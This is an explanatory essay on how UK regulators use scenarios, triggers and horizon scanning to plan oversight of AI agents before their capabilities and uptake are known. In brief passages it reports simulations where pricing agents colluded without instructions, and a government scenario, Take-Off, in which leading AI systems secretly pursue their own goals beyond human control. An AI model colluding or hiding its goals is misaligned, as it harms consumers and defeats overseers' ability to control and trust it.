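# Planning regulation of AI agents before their capabilities and uptake are known

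## Why regulators plan for AI agents before the facts are in

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out several steps towards a goal, using tools and with limited supervision. A chatbot can suggest holidays, but a user can tell an agent to find a week in Portugal for under £900 and book it. The agent splits the request into smaller tasks, searches several travel sites, compares the prices with fees included, fills in the forms, accepts the terms and pays. Its tools are the search engine, the travel sites and the payment service. The user might have to approve the payment on their phone, or might not check anything until the confirmation email arrives.

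Regulators of consumer markets, finance, communications and personal data have to decide how to oversee AI agents without knowing how capable agents will become or how widely people will use them. Planners of flood defences, transport links and energy supply have long had to make commitments under similar uncertainty, and many of the methods a regulator can use for agents come from their work.

Capability means what agents can do, how reliably, and with how little help. Adoption means how many people and organisations use agents, for what tasks, and how much authority they give them. Adoption depends on more than capability. An agent that books holidays perfectly will still have few users if airlines block it from their sites or if people won't trust it with a payment card. A mediocre agent could spread quickly if a phone maker switched it on by default.

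The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), through which four UK regulators coordinate their work on digital markets, takes a similar view. In *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026), it lists nine influences on adoption, of which reliability is only one. Others include the prevailing commercial models, the level of platform integration, and whether commercial arrangements let agents act for their users across different services. Regulation is also on the list, so a regulator that waits to see how adoption turns out still helps to determine it.

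The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), one of the four regulators, oversees data protection. In its own report on agents, it treats capability and adoption as separate uncertainties over the next two to five years and builds four scenarios from them.

### What existing law already covers

The other members of the DRCF are the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the communications regulator Ofcom. In March 2026 all four agreed that AI agents fall under existing UK regimes. Data protection, consumer, financial and competition law still apply, as do online safety duties. A firm that hands a task to an agent remains legally responsible for the result.

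DRCF works through the case of a large retailer whose assistant recommends products, books deliveries, issues refunds and applies loyalty discounts:

- If the assistant alone makes decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on a customer, which may include offering credit, data protection law requires meaningful human involvement.
- If it recommends store credit or insurance, the FCA's Consumer Duty may apply, which requires firms to deliver good outcomes for their customers.
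- If it looks through other retailers' websites for a substitute when an item is out of stock, it could count as a search service under the Online Safety Act. The provider would then have to assess and reduce the risk that users come across fraud or content harmful to children.
- The CMA could act on unfair contract terms or on steering customers away from rivals' offers, and, under competition law, on an agent that passed commercially sensitive information to competitors.

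Regulators already have a good deal of law to enforce, but it may not work well on agents. Much of it assumes that a customer makes one decision at a time and knows which firm is on the other side. An agent can pull personal data from several sources, choose a product, accept the terms and pay without the customer experiencing any of these as a separate choice. Responsibility can also be split among the company that built the model, the company that turned it into a product and the company that deployed it. Respondents to the DRCF's call for views asked the regulators to clarify who is responsible for what. Regulators therefore still have to decide what to add to existing law, and when.

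As of late 2026, UK regulators broadly rely on existing law and supplement it with guidance. The CMA has published guidance on complying with consumer law when using agents, and the ICO is responsible for drafting a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions. As of the March paper, the FCA had no requirements specific to agents. Meanwhile, firms have moved towards offering agents to the public. Reuters' *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator*, from December 2025, reported that NatWest, Lloyds and Starling were preparing trials with retail customers, and that the FCA's chief data officer expected consumer applications to arrive "in earnest" early in 2026. Reuters also reported that firms were unsure how the European Union's AI Act would treat agents in finance. In March 2026, DRCF described most practical deployments as either assistants that propose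 next steps or operators that complete a bounded task once a person has authorised it, and said more independent systems were still largely theoretical. The underlying models have improved quickly since then, so that description is not a reliable guide to what agents can do now.

### The dilemma of control

In his classic *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge argued that societies can steer a technology easily while it is young, but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. They learn enough later, but "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

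*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) retells Collingridge's example of the motor car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how cars were designed and used, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution or the problems with leaded petrol. By the time the damage was obvious, decades later, change had become very hard because of entrenchment. Technologies come to depend on one another, so changing one means changing many. AI agents could become entrenched in the same way. Suppose shops rebuild their websites for agents, firms close their call centres, and customers lose the habit of comparing prices themselves. A rule requiring a person to approve every purchase would then disrupt the shops, firms and customers that had come to rely on agents.

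Regulators have sometimes managed to control new technologies without acting too soon or too late. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, reviews some forty years of environmental and safety regulation. The successes it describes include controlling pollution from new technologies whose emissions behaved in familiar ways, as well as regulating nuclear power and civil aviation, where operators built in many layers of precaution. Regulators struggled more when the mechanism of harm was new, as when chemists discovered that chlorofluorocarbons destroy ozone. They also struggled when the harm depended heavily on how people chose to use a technology, and when a single name covered a loose collection of different capabilities. The article gives artificial intelligence as an example of that last difficulty, because a rule aimed at the name can easily catch harmless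 uses and miss dangerous ones.

Harms from agents fall on both sides of this divide. A wrong booking or a leaked email is a familiar harm, even if the technology is new, and regulators don't need much more evidence before dealing with it. Other harms would come from agents acting on one another. DRCF cites simulations in which agents built on language models settled on prices above the competitive level although nobody had told them to collude. Suchitra Nair of the consultancy Deloitte told Reuters that many agents reacting to the same market signal could move deposits at once and speed up a bank run. The evidence for these harms comes from controlled settings and expert judgement, and Collingridge's dilemma is most serious for harms of this second kind.

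Collingridge's partial remedy was to prefer decisions that are easy to correct, meaning that mistakes are found quickly and cheaply, do little damage in the meantime, and cost little to undo. That seems like good advice for anyone writing rules about agents. Croy objects that keeping decisions correctable also costs money, and that nobody can decide how much to spend on it without estimating how frequent and severe the mistakes will be. Collingridge had denied that such estimates were possible early in a technology's life. Croy replies that most technologies fall somewhere between complete ignorance and knowledge that arrives too late, and that some prediction is usually possible. This seems right for agents, since regulators already know a lot about online fraud, mis-selling and unfair terms.

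Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, point out that Collingridge was not very specific about what "early" and "late" mean. A regulator who accepts his argument therefore cannot tell from it whether AI agents are closer to the early stage, like the car in 1908, or the late stage, like the car in 1980.

### Acting too early and acting too late

Regulators can therefore act too early, writing a rule for products that never arrive or that work differently from what the drafters imagined. They can also act too late, after people have been harmed and firms have built their businesses around the practice that caused the harm.

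Regulating too early first burdens the firms that pay to comply. It also harms customers who would have gained from products that a rule delayed or prevented, and who may never learn what they missed. DRCF mentions disabled people and people with limited English, for whom an agent could simplify forms, read a page aloud or translate it. A badly aimed early rule can also fail to protect anyone. *Social Control of Technological Risks* reports that when legislators tried to ban cloning and stem-cell research, researchers easily worked around the legal limits.

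When regulators act too late, the first people harmed are those whom agents fail. For instance, an agent may wrongly refuse a customer a refund, and the customer may be unable to work out which company to complain to. Delay can also harm people who have never used an agent, such as the other depositors at a bank that suffers a run. Firms eventually have to rebuild systems that they could have designed differently at the start.

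Political pressure is unlikely to balance these errors. The UCLA article says the benefits of an innovation tend to be concrete, immediate and private, while its harms tend to be diffuse, delayed and collective. Companies that sell agents know what a rule would cost them, while future victims do not yet know they will be harmed. This pushes governments to regulate late, though perhaps less strongly after a scandal. How much the delay matters depends on the harm. Governments let millions of dirty cars onto the roads before they began to clean them up. Controls eventually caught up, but the article calls this a success only if the environment was resilient enough to avoid sudden collapse or irreversible damage in the meantime. A wrongly denied refund meets that condition because the firm can still pay it, but a bank run may well not.

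### Deep uncertainty, and why a forecast isn't enough

If regulators could put reliable probabilities on the different futures, they could weigh the two errors and choose the rule with the lowest expected loss. An insurer does something like this with holiday cancellations. It doesn't know which customers will cancel, but it has years of claims to work from. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight called this calculable kind of uncertainty "risk" and distinguished it from uncertainty that nobody can calculate.

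Under deep uncertainty, experts cannot agree on the probabilities, or even on the full range of outcomes. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* adds disagreement about how the system works and how to value the results. All of these arise with AI agents. Nobody has a tested model of how greater reliability leads to greater use, or a long record of past cases from which to calculate the odds. People who agreed on every fact could still disagree about whether saving an hour on household bills is worth weakening the habit of shopping around.

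Plans can go badly wrong when planners treat deep uncertainty as ordinary risk. Most forecasts of passenger numbers for the Channel Tunnel left out competition from low-cost airlines and the price cuts ferry operators would make in response to the tunnel. Twenty years after it opened in 1994, the tunnel still carried less traffic than predicted. More careful calculation would not have helped much, because the forecasts omitted the decisive factors.

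Forecasting estimates how likely an outcome is. Foresight is the organised study of several possible futures, usually to find out how a decision would fare in each. OECD's *Strategic Foresight for Better Policies* (2019) draws a sharper contrast. It says that forecasting tries to predict one "correct" version of the future, while foresight uses several plausible ones, chosen for their usefulness in making policy. This is a little unfair to forecasters, many of whom give probabilities across a range of outcomes, but officials often do take a forecast's central number and plan around it.

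Two predictions from the research firm Gartner, which Reuters reported together, show the difficulty of planning around a single forecast. Gartner expected 40% of financial services firms to be using agents by the end of 2026. It also expected companies across all industries to cancel more than 40% of their agent projects by the end of 2027, because of rising costs and unclear business value. Both could come true, but a regulator who planned around the first would prepare for rapid growth, while one who planned around the second might decide to wait. In a foresight exercise, the regulator would treat rapid growth and widespread cancellation as two possible futures and consider what a proposed rule would do in each. Forecasts are still useful, and *Futures and foresight*, from the OECD's Observatory of Public Sector Innovation (OPSI), describes forecasting and foresight as complementary.

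### Indicators, thresholds, triggers and lead time

A regulator cannot tell from a set of foresight scenarios which one is coming true. To find out, it has to measure something, and it should decide in advance how to respond to the results. Describing this process requires four terms.

An indicator is a quantity that someone measures repeatedly to show how something is changing. A threshold is the value of an indicator at which something is supposed to happen. A trigger is a threshold combined with a named decision-maker, a response and a deadline. Lead time is the time from the decision to act until the new rule takes effect.

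Suppose that every quarter a regulator measures the share of online card payments that agents make. This share is the indicator, and the regulator sets a threshold of 2%. The threshold alone obliges nobody to act. It becomes part of a trigger once the regulator commits its head of consumer policy to open a consultation on compulsory spending limits within 30 days of the share reaching 2%. The lead time is the 18 months it then takes to consult, draft the rules and give firms time to adapt.

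If the share doubles every six months, it grows from 2% to 16% in the 18 months officials take to bring the limits into force. To have the limits in force at 2%, the regulator would have had to decide 18 months earlier, when the share was 0.25%. At that level, the regulator would have little evidence of harm to justify a rule, and an ordinary survey might not detect the payments.

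## Building scenarios for AI agents

In the card-payment example, the regulator already knew what to measure. Usually a regulator first has to work that out by asking which changes in agents would alter its job. Scenarios help by describing possible futures in enough detail for officials to ask what they would do in each. UK regulators have used a scenario matrix for agents, a grid of four futures made by combining two uncertain factors, each set to low or high.

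### From a list of drivers to four futures

The Government Office for Science, which advises UK ministers and officials on scientific evidence, explains how to build a matrix in *The Futures Toolkit* (2024). A group of at least six people starts by listing drivers, the forces already changing the area that a regulator oversees. It lists as many as it can under political, economic, social, technological, legal and environmental headings.

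For its work on agents, the ICO looked at technical drivers such as the cost of training models, and at economic ones such as investment, the savings firms hope to make on staff, and the fear of being left behind. Some of these drivers could have opposite effects. The ICO's *Annex II* cites researchers who expect large models to need billion-dollar investments by 2027, which could limit the field to a few rich companies. It also cites evidence that the computing power needed for a given performance in computer vision is falling threefold each year, which would allow more companies to enter.

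Most of the ICO's drivers encourage wider use of agents. Obstacles such as public distrust and unclear liability appear mainly in the scenarios. Other groups could easily show the same bias, so it is worth asking participants directly what would slow adoption.

The group next places each driver on a chart according to how much it matters and how certain its outcome is. Officials can act at once on drivers that matter and have a predictable outcome. Drivers that matter but could go either way are "critical uncertainties", and these are the raw material for scenarios. The group then:

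1. takes at least ten critical uncertainties and describes two opposite outcomes for each, which become the ends of an axis
2. sorts the axes into two categories, for instance technological and social, and votes for the most important and uncertain one in each
3. crosses the two winners to make four futures
4. discusses how work, shopping, politics and so on would differ from today in each future, and gives each a name
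5. writes the four up as short narratives
6. asks what each future would mean for the policy in question.

The two axes should be independent. If a high value on one always brought a high value on the other, two of the four futures could never happen. Capability and adoption are only partly independent, since people are more likely to use agents that work, but all four combinations are possible.

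In the last step, participants imagine living in each of the four futures and write three recommendations that would make the policy work there. The Office's worksheet for running the workshop, *Scenarios*, lists this step as optional, but it is the one a regulator needs most, because without it the team has no recommendations to act on.

Building scenarios doesn't take many people or much time. *The Futures Toolkit* calls for at least eight to twelve people and four or five hours, plus time for writing up. It also recommends looking at least five years ahead, and usually ten to twenty. The ICO looked only two to five years ahead, which seems sensible for a technology that changes this fast but leaves less time to prepare. With a lead time of 18 months, a regulator planning for a future two years away has six months to decide.

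### The ICO's four futures

The ICO's *Scenarios for the future of agentic AI*, published in January 2026, uses capability and adoption as its two axes. The ICO wanted factors that could plausibly end up high or low and would greatly affect information rights and regulation. It saw capability as uncertain because the people it consulted called agents inevitable but also described serious technical barriers. Adoption was uncertain because many technologies never catch on, for lack of demand or a workable business model.

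The capability axis covers autonomy, reliability, effectiveness, the range of tasks an agent can handle, and how well it copes with complex goals or vague instructions. It also includes alignment, which is roughly whether a system pursues the goals that people intend. At the low end, agents are little better than the chatbots and automated decision tools of 2025, and they fail unpredictably. At the high end, they solve harder problems in more settings with less supervision, and some can write and edit their own code. The ICO assumes that developers in the high-capability futures have become better at controlling agents.

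Low adoption means people use agents in certain sectors or for specific tasks. High adoption means agents are nearly everywhere and built into many other systems. The ICO expects adoption to vary across sectors in every scenario.

| Future | Capability | Adoption | Main source of harm | Work for the ICO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce, simple agents | Low | Low | A few organisations give weak agents jobs they can't do | Complaints and data breaches, in manageable numbers |
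| Just good enough to be everywhere | Low | High | Agents make frequent mistakes in shopping, banking and public services | Heavy demand for intervention, with complaints that become familiar over time |
| Agents in waiting | High | Low | People misuse agents that work well | Few cases, but complex ones, and no two alike |
| Ubiquitous agents | High | High | Agents invade privacy while working as intended, or people use them to build unlawful software | Agents in everyday casework, and highly complex investigations in which mistakes are hard to spot |

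An agent's capability mostly changes the kind of harm it can cause. If a weak shopping agent sends a customer's purchase history to the wrong retailer, that is an ordinary data breach, which the ICO knows how to deal with. A more capable agent might search a dozen sites at its user's request and compile an accurate profile of a neighbour. The agent would have worked correctly, and the ICO would have to decide whether anyone should have been collecting the information at all.

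Adoption mostly changes the number of cases, and capability and adoption together suggest what staff a regulator should have. Weak agents in wide use would call for many caseworkers and standard guidance on common errors. Capable agents in limited use might need only a small team of technical investigators. If agents became both capable and common, the ICO would need caseworkers and investigators, and perhaps its own agents to search through the other agents' activity.

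The second future deserves more attention than it is likely to get, because it could happen without any technical progress. The ICO suggests it could result from aggressive marketing, users who don't know about the agents' flaws, users who decide that a limited agent is good enough, and organisations under pressure to deploy something. Some users would skip the human checks that weak agents need, because checking is expensive. A regulator that watched only for more capable models could miss these causes.

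In the third future, "agents in waiting", the ICO suggests that use may be low for reasons including cost, distrust and a lack of rules on governance and liability. The name suggests that wide adoption will come eventually, but the scenario leaves that open. *The Futures Toolkit* warns against names that make one future sound better than another, and a name that hints at what will happen next can bias a discussion in a similar way.

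### The same matrix in a workshop of four regulators

The DRCF reused these futures for its March 2026 paper. It invited specialists from the ICO, CMA, FCA and Ofcom to a workshop, where they looked in each future for regulatory synergy, where overlapping powers would let regulators save effort by working together, and regulatory friction, where their remits seem to conflict. The specialists also discussed new kinds of harm from each regulator's point of view, barriers to adoption, and how regulators might set expectations.

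Customer data is a likely source of friction between the CMA and the ICO. Respondents to the DRCF's call for views warned that, unless people can move their data easily, a few firms that already hold it may dominate the market for personalised agents. This gives the CMA a reason to want data to move freely. The ICO, however, enforces data minimisation, which limits firms to the personal data they need for a given purpose. A customer who switches agents may want to transfer everything the old provider held about them, and it is not obvious how much of that the new provider needs. Regulators could settle such questions case by case while few people use agents, but if agents were everywhere, they would need a common position early, before firms had built their systems around different answers.

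Participants thought that cybersecurity, and data protection throughout an agent's life, would matter at any level of capability or adoption, so a regulator can work on these without knowing how agents will develop. However, DRCF arranged most of its findings by subject, such as governance or competition, so readers can't easily tell which of its other concerns would matter less if agents stayed weak or rare.

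### The government's five futures

The Government Office for Science has built two sets of AI scenarios for use across government, both with more than two axes. It made the first set in 2023, in time for that November's AI Safety Summit, and published it as *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025).

The team began with 27 uncertainties and sorted them into five groups: capability, access to AI systems, safety, use, and the geopolitical context. It gave each group two extreme outcomes for 2030, which produced 32 possible combinations, far too many to write up. The team therefore compared each outcome with every outcome in the other groups and removed combinations that seemed implausible or incoherent. Ruling out very capable AI with low use, for example, would remove eight of the 32 combinations, because the outcomes in the other three groups can combine in eight ways. Thirteen combinations remained, and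 experts voted to choose a final five that were varied and interesting.

The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) replaced that set in June 2026. Its six axes are capability, distribution and access, security, adoption, effect on jobs, and global cooperation. There are six because the team separated AI's effect on jobs from adoption, which is how widely people use it. Each scenario has a score from 1 to 5 on every axis.

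In the Slow Burn scenario, AI progress slows and organisations limit what AI may do. Progress also slows in Open Frontier, but cheap models that anyone can download spread widely and criminals exploit them. In Augmented Growth, AI can do most remote workers' tasks, but people stay involved and many new jobs appear. AI can also do most of these tasks in Transformation Economy, and firms replace large numbers of staff. In Take-Off, AI outperforms experts at almost everything and the leading systems secretly pursue goals of their own.

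| 2026 future | Capability | Adoption | Closest 2023 future | Capability | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 1 | AI Disappoints | 1 | 2 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 3 | AI "Wild West" | 3 | 3 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 4 | None | – | – |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 5 | AI Disrupts the Workforce | 4 | 3 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 4 | Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | 5 | 5 |
| None (merged into Take-Off) | – | – | Unpredictable Advanced AI | 5 | 2 |

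The scores are relative to what seemed plausible when each team wrote, so a score of 1 from 2023 and a score of 1 from 2026 describe different levels of AI.

### Two axes or six

A two-axis matrix is easy to remember and covers all four combinations of its two factors. Neighbouring scenarios differ in only one factor. If a limit on agents' spending works among "scarce, simple agents" but fails when agents are "just good enough to be everywhere", officials know that adoption made the difference.

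With six axes, it is much harder to tell why a rule works in one scenario and fails in another. Slow Burn and Open Frontier, for example, have the same capability score but differ on the other five axes, so officials would have to work out which difference was responsible. Six axes also allow many more possible futures. There are 64 combinations if each axis has two possible scores, and 15,625 if each has five. The government set contains five scenarios, so a great deal depends on the judgement of the people who chose them.

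Six axes separate factors that the ICO's grid combines. Security is probably the most important of these. Take-Off scores 5 for capability and 1 for security. The ICO's matrix has no natural place for a future with powerful agents that nobody can control, because it includes good alignment in capability. The ICO's axes also omit ownership, although the narrative for "ubiquitous agents" mentions dominant suppliers. In Transformation Economy, two American companies develop the leading systems that most users rely on. The number of companies supplying agents could matter more to the CMA than the agents' capability.

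A regulator with limited time is probably better off starting with the ICO's grid. It could then write a second version of each high-capability future, in which agents are powerful but hard to control, for a total of six futures, still few enough to discuss in a day. The five government scenarios are more useful for checking afterwards whether the grid has left out something important, such as a trade conflict that cuts off access to the best models.

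### How scenarios can mislead

Critics have long complained that a matrix leaves out too much. Roth (2024), in *n factorial scenarios*, objects that even sophisticated designs often reduce the future to two key factors. Planners also disagree about what a matrix is. *Re-thinking the 2X2 scenario method* reports that interpretations vary significantly even within a single school of scenario planning, so two regulators who have both built a matrix may have used quite different methods.

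A single axis can also hide changes that go in different directions. The ICO admits that agents might become much faster without becoming much more reliable, but considers one combined measure of capability good enough for its purposes. That is reasonable for a first discussion, but not for writing rules. If agents that make 100 purchases an hour, one of them wrong, become ten times faster but no more accurate, they will make ten wrong purchases an hour. A cap on transactions or a pause before payment would help with the speed, while the error rate calls for testing and refunds. A combined measure of capability would do little to help the regulator choose among these remedies.

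The ICO also assumes no future, even at the high end of its scale, in which agents radically advance AI research and so cause an exponential rise in capability. The Government Office for Science includes such a future in its Take-Off scenario, where the leading systems outperform experts from 2029, which is within the ICO's two-to-five-year horizon. AI speeds up AI research to some degree in all five of the office's scenarios, even Slow Burn.

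There is a case for the ICO's choice, since a data protection regulator can't do much about an AI arms race and one extreme scenario could dominate the workshop. But rapid progress would matter to the ICO even if it stopped far short of Take-Off, because agents could move from the low end of its scale to the high end while officials were still consulting on a rule.

The 2026 government set has a different gap. It is generally based on the assumption that higher capability will lead to higher adoption, because more reliable systems will have more uses and earn more trust. No future in the set combines a capability score of 3 or more with an adoption score below 4. The 2023 set included one, Unpredictable Advanced AI, with capability at 5 and use at 2, but the team merged it into Take-Off. The Government Office for Science acknowledges that capable AI could coexist with low adoption if access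 is restricted or if legal and cultural barriers persist. But a department that tests its plans only against the five 2026 futures won't learn how those plans would perform in the ICO's "agents in waiting" scenario.

The gap can grow when others reuse the scenarios. The Department of Health and Social Care assumed high capability and chose three of the five futures for its own study: Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. All three score 4 or 5 on adoption. The department treated the depth of adoption as uncertain, but it started from futures in which AI had already spread widely. A hospital system where excellent AI is available but hardly anyone uses it seems quite possible, and would have been worth including.

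The Government Office for Science treats the likelihood of its scenarios as outside the scope of its work, and the ICO gives no probabilities for its own. This is defensible under deep uncertainty, because precise numbers could give officials false confidence. But a regulator that divides its preparation equally among four scenarios is implicitly treating them as equally likely or equally serious. If officials made rough estimates, labelled them as such and revised them often, colleagues could at least debate them.

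Both Government Office for Science scenario sets exclude new UK policy so that departments can add a policy and see what changes. This is useful for testing, but it means that none of the scenarios shows how firms or the public might react to regulation. The team also deliberately left largely favourable scenarios out of the first set, then added Augmented Growth in 2026 partly to give a more balanced picture.

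Finally, AI scenarios date quickly. The team that made the 2023 set warned that parts of it might soon be out of date. The set became public in April 2025, about a year and a half after the summit, and its replacement followed 14 months later. At the low end of its capability axis, AI in 2030 was still limited to "call and response" under human oversight. By February 2026, according to figures from the testing organisation METR quoted by the Government Office for Science, the best models could complete software tasks that take people around 12 hours with about a 50% success rate, up from four minutes in March 2024. The low end of the range for 2030 was already out of date.

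The ICO's grid may have the same problem. It placed low capability close to the technology of its day. Five months later, even the lowest capability score in the government set described AI that could match a competent human assistant on well-defined tasks and deal with services for a user. Consumer agents could still lag behind models that write software, so the ICO's two low-capability futures are not necessarily obsolete. But a regulator using the grid now should first revise the low end of the capability scale, then set a date to revise it again.

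### Neither set has triggers

Neither the ICO nor the Government Office for Science attaches thresholds or fixed responses to its scenarios. The ICO comes close to naming an indicator when it calls the rate of adoption, and its concentration across sectors, an important metric to follow. But it does not say what level of adoption would mean that "ubiquitous agents" had arrived, or what it would do then. In *Next steps*, the ICO promises industry workshops, market monitoring, new guidance and work on a statutory code, but it ties none of these to a particular scenario.

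DRCF similarly says that its members will monitor developments and adapt. It does call for clear thresholds at which an agent must ask a person for approval, but these wouldn't oblige a regulator to do anything.

The Government Office for Science suggests that readers work out for themselves how they would know which future they were moving towards, and what they would need to measure. Its economic assumptions offer a starting point. In the Augmented Growth scenario, around half of businesses have adopted AI, compared with about one UK firm in four that used it in early 2026. A regulator could use the official business survey to track how fast adoption approaches the level in the scenario.

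A regulator would need to revise these numbers before using them as thresholds. They cover firms that use any kind of AI, including those that only use a chatbot to draft emails, and don't measure how much authority firms have given to agents. The one-half figure also describes 2030, when the scenario has already happened, so the threshold would need to be lower.

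## Scanning for early signals and using forecasts

AI scenarios can go out of date within months, so a regulator that has built them needs regular updates on what agents can do and who is using them. Horizon scanning is the regular search for early signs of change that may matter to a regulator. These signs, called signals, are often small, such as a phone maker announcing a new feature or a dozen customers making the same odd complaint.

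### The scanning cycle

A scanning team goes through five steps and then starts again:

1. choose which sources to read and which people to ask
2. log each signal, with its date and the evidence for it
3. filter out signals that are trivial or outside the regulator's powers, and score the rest by impact, likelihood and nearness, meaning how soon the effects would arrive
4. give each remaining signal an owner, a named person who has to decide what to do about it
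5. set the date of the next look.

The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) runs a well-documented version of this cycle. EU law requires it to search systematically for emerging risks, and experts from 28 countries meet twice a year to discuss what it finds (Bottex and Maggiore, 2026, *EFSA Horizon Scanning*). EFSA's sources include an insurer's report on future risks, the World Economic Forum's annual risk report and a United Nations study of AI in food safety (EFSA, 2026).

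Most signals that the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) examines don't turn out to be emerging risks. In 2025 it considered 55 topics, analysed 43 in depth and put 25 through a structured assessment (Georgiev, Chobanov and colleagues, *2025 EFSA Annual Report Emerging Risks and Horizon Scanning Activities*, 2026). Only four turned out to be emerging risks, and several others needed more information (Food Safety News, *Four emerging risks identified in EFSA report*, 2026). If a signal is still under analysis when a half-year cycle ends, the team looks at it again in the next one. Cyberattacks on the food supply chain are among the signals carried over in this way (Bottex and Maggiore, *Horizon Scanning Report*, 2026). EFSA also keeps a list of signals it has closed because someone has acted on them.

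The ICO uses a similar filter for Tech Horizons, its series of reports on emerging technologies. The ICO's *Annex our methodology* describes a "scan-of-scans", in which staff collect technologies from other organisations' recent foresight reports. The scan for the 2025 edition found more than 50 candidates. Staff scored them on the size and novelty of the privacy risks, on how mature and widespread each technology was likely to be in two to seven years, and on how fast it was changing. They chose four, tested their conclusions with outside experts and wrote scenarios that included indirect effects.

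The ICO's second criterion combines likelihood and nearness. In October 2025, after requests for more transparent decisions, members of EFSA's network tried out novelty, magnitude, likelihood and reliability of evidence as criteria (EFSA, 2026). The ICO's published criteria don't include reliability of evidence. A regulator of AI agents should probably add it, because many early signals about agents come from companies that sell them.

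Suppose a consumer regulator logs three signals in one week and scores impact and likelihood out of five:

| Signal | Evidence | Impact | Likelihood | Nearness | Owner | Next look |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A phone maker will switch on a shopping agent by default | Company announcement | 4 | 4 | 6 months | Head of consumer policy | In a month |
| Pricing agents settle on high prices without instructions to collude | Simulations only | 5 | 2 | 2 years or more | Chief economist | In six months |
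| Agents renew subscriptions that customers had cancelled | Twelve unchecked complaints | 2 | 5 | Now | Head of complaints | In two weeks |

It is better to keep the scores separate and compare nearness with lead time than to multiply impact by likelihood and work down the list. Multiplying would tie the second and third signals at 10, although one needs months of research and the other a few phone calls. If a new rule takes 18 months, the phone maker's agent will reach customers a year before any rule could take effect, so the head of consumer policy would have to rely on existing law, guidance or a conversation with the company.

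### Choosing how to scan

Scanning broadly takes a lot of reading. Analysts at the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory used to review up to 800 articles a month, and only about 1% yielded anything they could act on, according to the Government Analysis Function's *Innovative Horizon Scanning Identifies the Science and Technology of the Future*. The laboratory has since automated the search. In *Agent-Supported Foresight for AI Systemic Risks*, Fröhling, Giaconia and colleagues (2026) go further and use AI agents to generate a broad list of risks, which experts then judge. This seems a good division of labour, since experts can quickly reject a poor suggestion but can't assess a risk that nobody has listed. Judging the risks is still the harder job. The OECD's *Building capacity in technology horizon scanning*, which draws on 129 scanning exercises from 2020 to 2025, lists interpreting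 early signals among the main challenges.

The ICO publishes one series for breadth and another for depth. Tech Horizons covered four technologies in 2022, eight in 2024 and four in 2025, while each Tech Futures report examines a single field at length. The ICO published a Tech Futures report on AI agents in January 2026, although they had never been a headline topic in Tech Horizons. The closest entry there was "personalised AI" in 2024. A regulator that waits for a topic to appear in the broad report before studying it closely may therefore start too late.

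Scanners also have to decide whom to ask. When the four DRCF regulators launched their joint programme, *Joining up on future technologies* (2021) promised an "always open" mailbox through which anyone could report a development. The DRCF also planned to visit start-ups in cities such as Manchester and Edinburgh, and to hold meetings of invited experts. The joint scanning team again combined open and invited contributions for its 2026 paper on agents.

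An open call can turn up things that officials would not have thought to ask about, but people with something to sell are more likely to answer than people who have lost £40 to a faulty agent. An expert panel is easier to question, though its members may all read the same papers and miss the same signals. A regulator could use open calls to collect signals and a panel to score them, then check complaints data for problems that neither the respondents nor the panel mentioned.

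Organisations scan for early signals at very different intervals. The ICO calls Tech Horizons annual, but it published no edition in 2023. EFSA works in six-month cycles. The environment department, Defra, collects signals every day and develops the six most novel each fortnight, according to *Weak signals and trend analysis horizon scanning*.

For AI, a yearly scan may be too slow. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) argue that annual assessments will come too late to inform decisions if AI becomes able to do most economically valuable work at least as well as people in the late 2020s. They recommend tracking indicators in real time, much as quantitative traders do, and looking for sudden jumps as well as trends. They suggest measures such as the length of task that agents can complete alone, scores on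 tests that developers can't see in advance, and researchers' accounts of how much AI helps them. No single measure is reliable enough, so they want officials to compare several and use the results to prompt reassessment, without committing anyone to a fixed response.

The argument for frequent scanning depends on fast progress, but even a regulator who is unsure about fast progress can accept it. Frequent scanning takes little work compared with rebuilding a rule that came too late. The main constraint is staff time, since officials can't hold a workshop every fortnight. They could collect signals continuously, score them monthly and study one or two in depth each year, with an extra review whenever a major model or consumer agent comes out. Regulators can also share the work. *Foresight and Anticipatory Governance in Practice* (Prítyi, Docherty and Lavery, 2022) describes a joint scanning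 service and database that Australian and New Zealand agencies have run since 2004.

### How scanning fails

Sometimes a team logs a signal and nobody has to act on it. *The DRCF's quiet warning to businesses on agentic AI* (2026), by the law firm Lewis Silkin, makes roughly this complaint about the DRCF's paper. It praises the scanning but says the paper lists serious risks and then proposes little more than further research and dialogue. This is slightly harsh, because the paper also records some firm commitments by individual regulators, such as the FCA's promise to publish an evaluation of its live AI testing by the end of March 2027. But that promise doesn't oblige anyone to deal with a particular risk on the list.

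The regulators have managed a clearer handover before. In its own work on agents, the ICO said the DRCF would study them and publish something in 2026, and the DRCF did so that March. An owner also needs enough authority to get colleagues to respond. Canada's central foresight body reports to a committee of deputy ministers, the country's most senior civil servants. Prítyi and colleagues found high-level support of some kind in every successful system they examined.

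People scanning for early signals can also mistake hype for evidence. According to the DRCF's *Horizon Scanning* (2023), its team held symposiums in 2022/23 on the metaverse (shared virtual worlds), Web3 (online services built on blockchains) and quantum technologies. AI had been on the team's list of possible subjects since 2021, and ChatGPT came out halfway through 2022/23. All three subjects were reasonable to study, but the metaverse and Web3 owed much of their prominence to excited companies and investors.

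A scan of other scans is especially likely to overcount evidence. If twenty reports repeat one consultancy's estimate, a topic can look well supported when it rests on that estimate alone. The log should therefore record where a claim first appeared and count all repetitions as one piece of evidence. The ICO's preference for technologies that have changed a lot in the past 18 months may also favour those that people are currently talking about.

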